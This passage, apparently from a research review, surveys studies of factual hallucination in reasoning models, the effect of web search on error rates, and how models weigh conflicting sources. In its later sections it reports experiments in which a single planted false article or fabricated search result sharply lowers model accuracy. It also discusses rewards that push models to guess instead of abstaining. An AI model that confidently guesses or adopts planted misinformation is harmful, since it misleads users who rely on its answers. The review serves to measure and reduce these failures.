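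Zhao and colleagues found that a longer chain of thought, as distinct from a longer answer, often led models to attempt more questions, but the effect varied between models and reversed in two of them. *HalluWorld* (2026), which tests models on controlled worlds whose true state the researchers know, found that reasoning had almost no overall effect on hallucination rates in newer models. GPT-5.5's rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and at high effort. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% without reasoning to 8.1% at its maximum. The exception was Claude's rate on questions about cause and effect, which rose from 19.7% to 27.1%. These tests supply the relevant information, so they are only indirect evidence about recall.

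Training a model to reason more briefly may help it abstain. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) used a reward that discouraged redundant reasoning, which cut the average chain of thought on unanswerable questions from 1,261 tokens to 591. But about 60% of the training questions were unanswerable, and the reward also counted correct abstentions. As in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, these conditions alone could explain much of the improvement in abstention.

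### New facts in fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning can damage knowledge the model already has. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it did not. Its accuracy on other facts it already knew peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When the researchers left those out, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

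New facts learned in fine-tuning seem to interfere with stored facts that the model represents in a similar way. Another explanation is that fine-tuning teaches a habit of always answering, which should do similar damage whether the new facts are about places with realistic names or random codes. To test this, the researchers taught the model invented facts of both kinds. Facts about places with realistic names caused more forgetting as their number grew, while even a million facts about random codes caused almost none. After learning that an invented city called Bergadena was in Greece, for instance, the model made mistakes about real cities such as Milan.

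This does not rule out a habit of guessing, because Kaplan and colleagues measured errors only on questions the model had previously answered correctly. A model could still answer all of those correctly and start guessing on questions it had never been able to answer.

Interference might help explain why many distilled models lost accuracy, since the chains of thought they imitate may include facts that only the larger model knew. Nobody appears to have tested this in reasoning models, and this study used only non-reasoning models. The damage may also be smaller with ordinary training data. During fine-tuning on 15,000 general instructions, accuracy rose, then fell by 7.4 points, ending only about 2.6 points below where it had started.

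### Objections to the incentive explanation

Non-reasoning models face many of the same incentives to guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that only one gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and even that one might score "I don't know" below an answer containing errors. Developers use such tests to compare all kinds of models. GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, answered a larger share of SimpleQA questions wrongly than o1 did. These tests alone therefore cannot explain why one reasoning model guesses more than another.

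The reward used in reasoning training is more specific to reasoning models, but some of them improved. GPT-5's reasoning models made fewer errors than their predecessors, and Yao and colleagues found better recall in models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The incentive explanation could still be right, because a developer can change the reward or add other training, but that possibility makes it hard to test on commercial models. No published score could count against the explanation if every rise in hallucination rates is attributed to training that rewarded guessing and every fall to the developer fixing the reward.

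Training does not seem to remove the ability to abstain. GPT-5 mini abstained on more than 80% of questions when Zhao and colleagues told it to answer only if it was sure, but on less than 2% of SimpleQA questions when Kalai and colleagues told it that only right answers earned credit. Rewards may mainly change how the model behaves when the user has not said how bad an error would be.

### Which causes have the most support

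The pretraining floor is the best-supported explanation for why language models make factual errors at all, backed by a proof and simulations. But it does little to explain a rise in errors after reasoning training.

Rewards that never favour abstention are the best-supported cause of such a rise in hallucination rates. Mathematically, these rewards should lead to more guessing, and controlled training experiments produced that increase and then reversed it. The main gap in the evidence is that the clearest experiments tested small models on unanswerable questions, not large models on facts they had forgotten, such as dates.

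The next explanation is unchecked false steps. They are common and often precede wrong answers, and training against them helps, but the evidence that they increased during reasoning training is indirect. The evidence for longer output as an explanation is mixed. Longer answers contain more errors in total, but longer reasoning leaves some models' error rates unchanged and lowers others'.

Experiments strongly support interference from new facts in ordinary models, but none yet support it in reasoning models. The argument from noisy updates is the weakest because it applies equally to abstentions and wrong answers, and part of it conflicts with how reinforcement learning usually behaves.

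## How much web search lowers error rates

If a model guesses because it cannot recall a fact, letting it look the fact up should prevent many of its errors. To measure the effect, researchers have to ask the same model the same questions with search on and off, because two different models could have different error rates for reasons other than search.

Web search eliminated about nine tenths of o3's errors on short factual questions. It eliminated between a quarter and three quarters of the false claims in o3's long answers, depending on the subject. Search seems to help less on questions that take several steps to research, though the evidence is limited.

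### GPT-5, o3 and o4-mini with browsing on and off

The GPT-5 system card has the most detailed comparison. OpenAI tested five reasoning models with and without browsing on the two halves of LongFact (broad concepts and specific objects) and on the FActScore biographies. The table gives the share of claims that were false, first with browsing off, then on. OpenAI also tested two non-reasoning models, gpt-5-main and GPT-4o, but only with browsing off.

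| Model | LongFact-Concepts | LongFact-Objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 5.9% → 4.5% | 7.9% → 5.1% | 24.2% → 5.7% |
| o4-mini | 2.3% → 3.1% | 9.6% → 4.1% | 37.7% → 5.1% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 1.1% → 0.7% | 1.4% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 0.9% → 0.6% | 1.8% → 0.8% | 3.7% → 1.0% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 0.9% → 0.9% | 3.1% → 1.9% | 7.8% → 2.1% |
| gpt-5-main | 0.8% (off) | 1.3% (off) | 6.9% (off) |
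| GPT-4o | 0.9% (off) | 1.1% (off) | 5.6% (off) |

Browsing helped most with biographies, where the five models' error rates fell by 73–86%. At these rates, a 35-claim biography by o3 would contain about eight false claims without browsing and two with it.

The likely reason is that many of the biographies are of little-known people, whose details rarely appear in a model's training text. This is an inference, because OpenAI did not break down its results by how well known each person was, but it fits Min and colleagues' earlier finding that ChatGPT made far more errors about obscure people.

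OpenAI measured error rates for o3 of 5.9% to 24.2% across the three sets without browsing, and 4.5% to 5.7% with it. Search seems to remove most of the errors that come from missing knowledge. The remaining errors seem to depend more on the model than on the subject, and could include misread pages, claims the model never looked up, and mistakes by the grader.

Browsing also made up for o4-mini's lack of knowledge. Without browsing, o4-mini correctly answered fewer than half as many SimpleQA questions as o3, and its biographies contained many more false claims. With browsing, it had a slightly lower error rate than o3 on all three sets.

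### Why GPT-5 without search did better than o3 with it

On all three sets, a smaller share of claims were false for gpt-5-thinking without browsing than for o3 with browsing. A plausible explanation is that gpt-5-thinking more often leaves out uncertain details. Better recall can't explain the difference, because the two models were almost equally accurate on SimpleQA without search.

OpenAI didn't publish the number of claims per response in these tests, so gpt-5-thinking's lower error rate may be partly due to shorter or vaguer answers. But on prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations, gpt-5-thinking made nearly as many correct claims as o3.

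GPT-4o had a 5.6% error rate on biographies without browsing. o3 reached about the same rate only with browsing, although it had done better than GPT-4o on SimpleQA. o3 evidently made up many details in its biographies, which a test with one-line answers would largely miss.

The high error rates in biographies are specific to o3 and o4-mini. gpt-5-thinking is also a reasoning model, but it made fewer errors than either non-reasoning model, so these results don't show that reasoning causes the errors.

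### When browsing makes answers worse

o4-mini's error rate on LongFact-Concepts rose from 2.3% to 3.1% with browsing. OpenAI gave no margins of error, so a change this small may be chance. But search can make answers worse if a model recalls a subject more reliably than it reads about it.

Suppose a model looks up a share s of its claims and gets a share e_p of those wrong. For the claims it makes from memory, the share is e_m. If the claims it looks up are neither easier nor harder than the rest, its overall error rate is

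s × e_p + (1 − s) × e_m

Search helps only when a model's error rate on the claims it looks up (e_p) is lower than its error rate on those claims from memory (e_m). For example, a model might look up 90% of its claims and get 4% of those wrong. If it would get 24% of its claims wrong from memory, search lowers its overall error rate from 24% to 6%. On an easier subject, where it would get only 2% wrong from memory, search raises the rate from 2% to 3.8%.

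Web pages may also lead a model to include exact figures and dates that it would otherwise leave out, which creates more chances for error.

### The grader searched the same web

OpenAI used o3 with browsing to check the claims. This complicates the comparison because a model with web search and its grader can rely on the same inaccurate page. In the invented example of the county clerk, a model could copy the wrong year from the family-history site, and the grader could then find the same site and mark the claim true. A model answering from memory is less likely to make an error that the grader will also find online.

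The grader therefore probably misses more errors when browsing is on, which would exaggerate the benefit of search. OpenAI's results can't show by how much. Missed errors are unlikely to explain most of a fall from 24.2% to 5.7%, but they might explain most of a fall from 1.1% to 0.7%.

### Short factual questions

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives results for o3 with browsing on SimpleQA and PersonQA, the two tests that had drawn attention to o3's errors three months earlier. The results without browsing come from other OpenAI reports. For SimpleQA, the table uses the August 2025 result because it is closest in date to the browsing results.

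| Test | Right, off → on | Wrong, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 54% → 95.4% | 46% → 4.6% |
| PersonQA | 59% → 96.6% | 33% → 2.4% |

With browsing, o3's hallucination rate on PersonQA fell from the widely reported 33% to 2.4%. Abstentions also fell, from about 8% to 1%, so o3 did not reduce its errors by declining to answer more often. OpenAI may have updated o3 between the tests, but that could explain only a small part of the change. Using the April result for SimpleQA (51% wrong), the relative reduction on that test is 91% instead of 90%.

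A model with web search might score well on SimpleQA partly because the questions and reference answers are public, so it could find the answers without doing any research. OpenAI discusses this problem, known as contamination, for other tests of ChatGPT agent. Contamination is unlikely to be the main explanation here, because o3 improved just as much on PersonQA, which is an internal test.

Some of o3's remaining errors may come from mistakes in the answer key. ChatGPT agent, a related model built for longer research, got 7.9% of SimpleQA questions wrong, more than o3. OpenAI's staff found cases in which the agent's more thorough research had exposed possible flaws in the key, such as inaccurate information on Wikipedia. Wei and colleagues estimate that about 3% of the questions are faulty, so differences between models that score above 90% are weak evidence of which one is more accurate.

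SimpleQA is also unusually well suited to search because its answers are short and fixed. In a long answer, the model has to check dozens of claims and may look up only some of them. This probably explains part of the gap between the 90% reduction on SimpleQA and the 24% reduction on LongFact-Concepts.

### Prompts from ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, on prompts resembling real ChatGPT conversations. The blog post *GPT‑5.2* (stephenvantran, 2025), citing the news site Mashable, reports a hallucination rate of 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking, falling to 5.8% with browsing.

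News reports often left out what these percentages counted. Aigazine, another news site, reports that 5.8% of GPT-5.2's responses had at least one major error, compared with 8.8% for GPT-5.1 and 7.3% for GPT-5. The GPT-5.2 figure matches the one with browsing, so the other two are presumably with browsing as well.

| Model | Responses with a major error, browsing off | Browsing on |
|---|---|---|
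| GPT-5 Thinking | 16.8% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 12.7% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.9% | 5.8% |

If this reading is right, browsing cut the share of responses with major errors by between a third and a little over half. GPT-5.1 did better than GPT-5 without browsing but worse with browsing, so improvement in answering from memory does not necessarily carry over to answers with search.

The share of claims that were wrong was much lower, at 0.8% for GPT-5.2 with browsing, according to Aigazine. OpenAI also reports a rate below 1% with browsing in each of five areas, including law, tax and current events. That must also be a share of claims, because a share of responses that low would make these areas far more reliable than ChatGPT conversations in general. *Introducing GPT-5.2* says that OpenAI used the highest reasoning setting for its launch comparison, so users at lower settings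 may see more errors.

These results shouldn't be compared with the ones OpenAI published when it released GPT-5. In August, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking with browsing made errors in 4.5% of claims and 4.8% of responses. In December, it reported 1.1% and 7.3% for the same model. The error rate for claims fell while the rate for responses rose, so OpenAI most likely changed the prompts, the grader or the way it counted claims.

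### Google's separate tests of recall and search

Google's FACTS suite scores models separately on recall and search. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe a recall test of 2,104 questions that are based on what users search for and have answers in Wikipedia. They kept only questions that five open models had all failed to answer. The search test has 1,884 different questions, many of which require combining several facts. Every model uses the same search engine, Brave, so no model gains an advantage from its own company's search technology.

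The shares of wrong answers below are calculated from the published accuracy and abstention rates.

| Model | Recall: right | Recall: wrong | Search: right | Search: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76% | 22% | 84% | 12% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 31% | 78% | 13% |
| o3 | 57% | 41% | 75% | 18% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 31% | 55% | 73% | 10% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16% | 16% | 68% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 35% | 64% | 24% |

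The two tests use different questions, and the search questions are harder, so the difference between a model's scores doesn't measure how much search helped. Search may have helped Gemini 2.5 Pro even though its two scores are nearly identical.

The results show that a model can do well at search even if it recalls few facts. GPT-5 mini recalled about a quarter as many facts as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it did better on the search test, with fewer than half as many wrong answers. It also abstained on 22.5% of the search questions, compared with 12.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 4.5 Opus answered more than half of the recall questions wrong, but only a tenth of the search questions.

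Searching more often did not guarantee higher accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and averaged 3.4 searches per question, fewer than o3's 4.6.

### Comparisons from 2026

There is less public evidence on the newest models. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports factual errors only for conversations that users had flagged and does not compare results with search on and off. Some academic studies from 2026 make this comparison, including *HalluHard*, which tested GPT and Claude models with and without search on a deliberately difficult set of conversations.

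*Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) tested five commercial models with and without their developers' own search tools. The models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were small or already old by then. The study's design shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of search. Every model answered in one step without search, but with search, three of the five first wrote a free-text answer, which a second step converted into a multiple-choice response. For Gemini and Mistral, the second step used only the free text, without the question or the options. A wrong choice could therefore come from the conversion instead of the search.

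Search was also optional for each model in the study, so results "with search" can include questions that the model answered entirely from memory. Including those questions would understate how much search helps when a model uses it.

Search lowered accuracy in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), which used SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test about safety, and BBQ, a test of social bias. On SafetyBench, accuracy with search was 84.4% through chat websites and 80.6% through developer interfaces. Without search, the developer interfaces were more accurate. The effect of search can therefore depend on whether someone uses the chat website or the developer interface.

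These tests don't measure factual recall, so the result doesn't conflict with the large gains on biographies and trivia. A BBQ question comes with a short scenario that contains all the relevant information, so web pages can add little except distraction. The result is still a reason not to search for every question.

### Why harder questions benefit less

Search can correct only the answers a model would otherwise get wrong. *DeepStress* (2026) measured how many questions models could answer without search. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5 mini got 69% right on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine facts from Wikipedia, but only 2% on BrowseComp-Plus, which requires much harder research. Search could therefore add at most 31 percentage points on HotpotQA and 98 on BrowseComp-Plus. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high added 8 points to the HotpotQA score but left the BrowseComp-Plus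 score at 2%.

Models make more errors on hard questions, but search often fixes few of them. Cheng and colleagues took simple questions from Wikipedia and replaced a name with a description, for example asking for the birthplace of "Yoko Ono's spouse" instead of "John Lennon". Gemini models available at the time got 30% of these questions right with search off and 38% with it on. That is about a ninth fewer failures, counting abstentions as failures, but the researchers don't specify whether both results came from the same model.

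Each extra step gives the model another chance to fail. If a model completes each step correctly with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all k steps correctly with probability pᵏ. One question in the FACTS search test requires the sum of the birth years of three Olympic boxers who are described but not named. The model has to identify three people and find three dates. Even with a 95% success rate at each of these six steps, it would get all six right only 74% of the time. After an early mistake, the model may also spend all its later searches on the wrong person.

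The choice of questions also affects the measured benefit of search. For one part of the FACTS search test, the researchers discarded every question that Gemini could answer with search, which makes search look less useful. They then removed from the whole test any question that Gemini 2.5 Flash could answer without search. That model later got 60% of the remaining questions right with search, but the filtering had set its score without search to zero, so the 60-point gain is a poor measure of how much search helps with ordinary questions.

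### What search cannot supply

A search tool can find only what someone has recorded and made accessible. Suppose a user asks what Harlan Voss earned before he became county clerk, or what he privately thought of his predecessor. His earnings might appear only in a tax file, and nobody may have written down his opinion. In those cases no search will find the answer, and the best the model can do is say so. If it guesses instead, it will make the same error as a model without search.

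When sources disagree, a search may find all the competing answers but no way to choose between them. ChatGPT agent's results on SimpleQA suggest that more research can even make it harder to justify a single confident answer.

The main tests leave out most of these cases. For the FACTS search test, Cheng and colleagues kept a question only if three people agreed that its answer was correct, unique and unlikely to change within five years. They also excluded disputed facts from the recall test. High scores with search therefore apply to questions that search can answer, and error rates could be considerably higher on questions about private or disputed matters.

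The requirement that answers stay the same over time, however, probably leads to an underestimate of how much search helps. It excludes questions about prices, office-holders and recent news, where a model's memory may be out of date and search should be particularly useful.

Missing records can also mislead a grader that relies on search. *HalluHard* warns that a search for a single programming function can wrongly return "not found". A grader that treats this result as proof that the model made up the function would count correct code as a hallucination.

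### Absolute and relative reductions

The absolute reduction is the drop in the error rate, in percentage points, and the relative reduction is the share of errors that search eliminated. Browsing eliminated about three quarters of the false claims in biographies written by both o3 and gpt-5-thinking, but the absolute reduction was 18.5 points for o3 and only 2.7 for gpt-5-thinking, which made few errors even without browsing.

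Rounding makes relative reductions imprecise when the error rates are this low. OpenAI reported gpt-5-thinking's rates on LongFact-Concepts as 1.1% and 0.7%, so the true reduction could be from about 29% to 43%. The ChatGPT rows combine figures from two secondary sources, and the last row counts abstentions as errors.

| Test | Model | Absolute reduction (points) | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
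| PersonQA | o3 | 30.6 | 93% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 41.4 | 90% |
| FActScore biographies | o4-mini | 32.6 | 86% |
| FActScore biographies | o3 | 18.5 | 76% |
| FActScore biographies | gpt-5-thinking | 2.7 | 73% |
| LongFact-Objects | o4-mini | 5.5 | 57% |
| LongFact-Objects | gpt-5-thinking | 0.6 | 43% |
| LongFact-Objects | o3 | 2.8 | 35% |
| LongFact-Concepts | gpt-5-thinking | 0.4 | 36% |
| LongFact-Concepts | o3 | 1.4 | 24% |
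| LongFact-Concepts | o4-mini | 0.8 increase | 35% increase |
| ChatGPT prompts, responses with a major error | GPT-5 Thinking | 9.5 | 57% |
| ChatGPT prompts, responses with a major error | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 5.1 | 47% |
| ChatGPT prompts, responses with a major error | GPT-5.1 Thinking | 3.9 | 31% |
| FACTS two-step questions | Gemini (2025 or earlier) | 8 | 11% |

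## How models choose among search results

Search can only prevent an error if the model relies on the right page, and search engines don't reliably separate accurate pages from outdated or false ones. In several experiments, models followed a false or misleading source even though they also had better evidence.

### How a wrong page gets into an answer

A false assumption in a question can lead a model to a wrong answer. *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) asked models which female artist was the only one to top Spotify's list of most-streamed artists every year from 2020 to 2022, although no woman did. OpenAI's o4-mini worked out that men had topped the list, but then assumed the question meant a list of women only and answered Taylor Swift. A search query based on such a question tends to bring up pages that share its assumption.

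Search engines also rank pages largely by how well they match a query, and a page can match a query without answering it. Another question asks for the most recent award that three pioneers of neural networks won together. The answer is a 2025 engineering prize, but most results feature their more famous 2018 Turing Award. Those pages are accurate and match most of the question's wording, but not "most recent".

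A model may also stop at the first page that supplies the right kind of answer. In the invented example of the county clerk, it may stop at the family-history site because that site gives a year. If it keeps searching, it may find four more sites that copied the same wrong year. Five pages then support 1983 and one supports 1987, although the five have a single origin.

### SealQA

SealQA is a set of questions for which a web search returns either a mixture of right and misleading answers or no right answer at all. Its main part, Seal-0, has 111 questions. Its developers kept a question only if GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, their mini versions and Meta's Llama 4 Scout all failed it in 10–15 attempts. Seal-Hard, a larger set of 254 questions, includes Seal-0 and other difficult questions that did not meet this standard.

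The table gives accuracy at high reasoning effort where that setting exists. The OpenAI models used ChatGPT's own search, while DeepSeek-R1 received Google results in its prompt.

| Model | Seal-0, search off → on | Seal-Hard, search off → on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0% → 0% | 15.0% → 20.5% |
| o4-mini | 4.5% (on) | 19.3% (on) |
| o3 | 14.4% (on) | 32.7% (on) |
| GPT-5 mini | 6.3% → 41.4% | 16.9% → 60.2% |
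| GPT-5 | 15.3% → 43.2% | 37.8% → 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4% → 1.8% | 22.4% → 11.0% |

GPT-4.1 scored zero on Seal-0 because the researchers chose questions that it failed. GPT-5's scores may be too high, because the questions were public by then and the researchers could not stop it from finding them online. o3 did not necessarily hallucinate on the 86% of Seal-0 questions it failed, because those failures include abstentions.

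People find these questions hard too. Five researchers tried 50 Seal-Hard questions that they had not written, with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question. They averaged 38.8% and the best scored 64%, while o3 scored 28% on the same questions.

Search halved DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on Seal-Hard. Accuracy fell most on questions whose answers never change, from 32.9% to 15.2%, but rose slightly on questions whose answers change within a year, from 6.2% to 7.8%. The search results seem to have displaced facts the model could recall. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that unnecessary searches can cause hallucinations by adding irrelevant text.

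Pham and colleagues report that o3-mini was just as vulnerable, but their figures conflict. In one table, its accuracy on Seal-Hard rises from 12.6% to 14.2% with search, and in another it falls from 14.6% to 12.2%.

### More thinking and more documents

Longer reasoning did not reliably help models deal with bad search results. On Seal-0, o3 got 11.7% right at low effort, 17.1% at medium and 14.4% at high, while o4-mini went from 6.3% to 5.4% to 4.5%. Pham and colleagues suspect that a longer chain of thought gives misleading material more influence. The evidence for a decline is weak, since o4-mini's drop is two questions out of 111.

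Irrelevant documents did more damage, at least to weaker models. The LongSeal test gave models one page with the answer and 12, 20 or 30 pages that looked relevant but did not help. When the useful page came first, GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 24.0% with 12 unhelpful pages to 3.9% with 30. GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy fell only from 32.7% to 29.5%, and the position of the useful page made little difference to it.

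GPT-4.1 answered 20.5% of the Seal-Hard questions correctly when it searched for itself and 48.0% when it was given only the useful page. Its failure rate therefore fell from about 80% to 52%, which suggests that roughly a third of its failures with search came from not finding or choosing the right page, and the rest from misreading the page or reasoning badly about it.

### Current scores on Seal-0

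Scores have risen considerably since o3. *Bathys* (Chen, Yuan et al., 2026) reports 65.8% for its own 27-billion-parameter search model and 61.3% for the far larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a gap of five questions. A 9-billion-parameter version of the search model also reached 61.3%, while the general-purpose model it was built from got 28.8%, so training in how to search evidently matters a great deal. The researchers blocked pages that might contain leaked answers, which makes these scores more credible than GPT-5's.

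*Glasseek* (2026) lists 51.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 28.0% for GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is unlikely to be so much worse at this than GPT-5, so the difference probably comes from the search tools and instructions. Such effects can be large. In *EvoSkill* (2026), Opus 4.5 scored only 26.6% when running in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Scores from different papers are therefore a poor basis for ranking models. Chen and colleagues list no Seal-0 scores for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8, so it is unclear whether the leading commercial models do better than Bathys.

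### What four assistants searched for and cited

SealQA's questions are deliberately difficult. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead examines ordinary use, drawing on 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. The conversations contain 67,625 search queries.

| Assistant | Queries | Queries per prompt | Results per query | Share of results cited |
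|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 48,226 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.3% |
| Claude | 2,936 | 1.8 | 9.2 | 19.9% |
| Grok | 12,371 | 4.6 | 9.0 | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek | 4,092 | 2.6 | 5.5 | 34.1% |

About 80% of the terms in an assistant's first query came from the conversation, so a user's mistaken assumption can easily carry over into the search. Later queries drew more on earlier results and became more specific about dates, places and names. This usually helps, but if an early page has the wrong date, a query that repeats it may favor other pages with the same mistake.

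The pages a model sees also depend on the assistant. Reddit and YouTube were the most common sites in ChatGPT's and Grok's results but were absent from Claude's. Ten sites supplied 21% of ChatGPT's results and 32% of Grok's.

The pages that assistants cited tended to come from more popular sites, as ranked by Tranco, than the search results as a whole. Amani and colleagues describe these sites as more authoritative, but Tranco doesn't measure accuracy, and a popular site such as Reddit can host both good and bad answers. The study therefore shows that assistants favor popular sites, but not that the pages they cited were better than the ones they passed over.

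The models also did not cite everything they used. In answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of the claims were supported only by search results that the answer did not cite.

The researchers also sent the same 1,000 prompts to four models through developer interfaces. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 140 of the prompts and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 825. The researchers then compared each model's answers with search on and off, using only the prompts for which that model had chosen to search. Search raised the factuality scores of GPT-5.3-chat, Grok-4.3 and DeepSeek-v4-flash by 0.5–0.7 points on a five-point scale but lowered Claude's from 3.41 to 3.29. That drop is too small to rely on, because the automated grader came within a point of human scores only 67–77% of the time.

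### Authority, popularity and repetition

To test whether models consider who is making a claim, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting facts about invented people, buildings and events. Because the subjects were fictional, the models could not use what they already knew. The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the probability of each answer:

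preference = P(A with sources named) − P(A without sources named)

Suppose a model gives answer A a 50% chance when neither A nor B has a source. If that rises to 70% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, the model's preference for the agency is 0.20.

The models generally favored government agencies most, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. This ranking is a sensible starting point when nothing else separates two claims, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% while keeping most of the original ranking.

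Most of the models rarely abstained when given the option, even though they had no way to tell which fact was true. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

This experiment didn't vary the dates of the sources. SealQA suggests that models have trouble with changing information, since o3 correctly answered 39.2% of the Seal-Hard questions whose answers never change but only 17.2% of those whose answers change within a year. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which scored 64.6% and 53.1%. Some of the difference may come from the models' ability to recall older facts rather than from how they weigh a page's date.

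### Impossible statistics that look rigorous

Models can also be swayed by the style of a source. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on workplace discussions in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. They measured how far a model moved towards one source:

reliance = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

where ŷ is the model's estimate, a is that source's figure and c is the average of the others. A score of 0 means that the model followed the others, and 1 means that it followed the single source.

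When one source disagreed with all the others and gave no explanation, it had almost no influence. Opus 4.5's reliance on that source was 0.68 when it described a plausible method and gave valid statistics, and 0.67 when the researchers made those statistics impossible. In one case, the source reported a rate with a margin of error of 0.03 percentage points from a sample of 2,400 people, when the normal margin would be over 50 times larger.

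Opus 4.5 identified the flaw every time when asked to review the claim on its own. In the group discussion, it questioned the figure in only 15% of its chains of thought, and in 65% of those cases it still sided with the source. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called one such figure suspicious but still gave it significant weight, settling on an estimate of 52–55%, close to the source's 49% and far from the other sources' average of about 82%.

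### False pages when accurate ones were available

A false web page can be even more influential. In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four artificial webs with 15,476 machine-written articles on invented subjects, so that models had to search for the answers. For each of 587 questions, they compared ordinary results with results that had one false article at the top of the first search.

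GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, and o3, o1 and GPT-4o had similar drops. Accurate articles were still available, usually with several supporting the true answer, while the false claim typically appeared in only one. The models could search up to 100 times but rarely searched more when the evidence conflicted. They also remained highly confident in their wrong answers.

The false article's position may not have been the main reason. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) tested agents that do longer research and found them nearly as likely to adopt misleading material lower in the results as at the top. Timing mattered much more. The agents adopted false conclusions about 40% of the time when the misleading material appeared before the research began, but 85.5% of the time when it appeared just before they wrote the final answer. Continuing the research evidently gives an agent a chance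 to correct an early mistake.

A single fabricated search result can be enough to make a model accept a false claim. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) studies networks of AI agents, but in one of its tests the models answered from search results without interacting with each other. They accepted a false claim 88.1% of the time when one of ten results was fabricated, and at least 98% of the time when five or more were.

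All these experiments ensure that the model encounters false material, so they measure how easily such material can mislead a model, not how often it does so in everyday searches. *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), which also tested manipulated web content, similarly warns about applying its results to the live web.

A model can also abandon a correct answer when no page has been planted. Asked how many times an American team had won a university programming competition since 1997, o3 noted a 2022 win by MIT and suspected it was the only one, but its final answer was zero. On both this question and the one about Spotify, the models had already found the information they needed to answer correctly.

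### What instructions and source lists changed

In tests by Pradhan and Goley, a general instruction to evaluate all sources carefully had no meaningful effect. A checklist naming the exact statistical problems made some models trust the impossible figures less, but it usually made them trust valid figures less too.

With the checklist, Opus 4.5's reliance on the source fell from 0.67 to 0.28 when the statistics were impossible and from 0.68 to 0.50 when they were valid. Pradhan and Goley call this blanket skepticism, which is too harsh, because the model became somewhat better at telling the two apart even though it also discounted good evidence. A user would also rarely know in advance which errors to put on the checklist.

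Asking a model to judge each source did not help much either. In *ConflictScore* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B rated the trustworthiness of its documents before revising its answers, and its TruthfulQA score rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

Instructions about how to search were more useful. *EvoSkill* used an automated system to write search procedures for Opus 4.5. One procedure required the model to consider different interpretations of the question, check several sources and make sure the answer was complete. The model's accuracy on Seal-0 rose from 26.6% to 38.7%. Bathys gained less from checking its search record and retrying when the check failed, which raised the larger model's score from 62.2% to 65.8%.

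Information about the user can make a model choose worse sources. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested six recent models with and without a stored note that the user distrusted mainstream media. The note raised the share of Claude Opus 5.5's answers that cited misinformation or conspiracy articles from 24% to 54%. The three OpenAI models never cited such articles in either condition. An answer can cite an article to reject it, so these figures are not error rates.

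A short list of sources helps only if it includes the right page and the reader can recognize it. In the SealQA test, human participants first searched freely, and then researchers gave them five links per question, one with the correct answer and four with conflicting or misleading information. Their average accuracy rose from 38.8% to 50.4%, though some of that gain may have come from a second try, and they still got about half the questions wrong.

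## Misreading pages that were retrieved

A model can find the right page and still give a wrong answer. In the SealQA test by Pham and colleagues, GPT-4.1 failed 52% of the hard questions even when the researchers gave it only the page it needed. Long answers give a model more chances to go wrong because it has to restate many separate details from its sources.

In *HalluHard*, a test of long answers with citations, web search made models much better at citing real sources. But on questions about research, 23% of claims by Claude Opus 4.5 and 46% of claims by GPT-5.2 Thinking still cited a real source that did not support them.

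### Five kinds of reading error

A model can find the right page but report a detail that belongs to a different person, event or date. Suppose a county web page says that Harlan Voss became deputy clerk in 1983 and clerk in 1987. A model that says he became clerk in 1983 has given the date of the wrong appointment.

Dropping a qualification turns a narrow statement into a general one. One answer in *HalluHard* cited a US court decision about the trademark "Fish-Fri" as authority for a general rule on puns in brand names. A human checker found that the decision stated no such rule.

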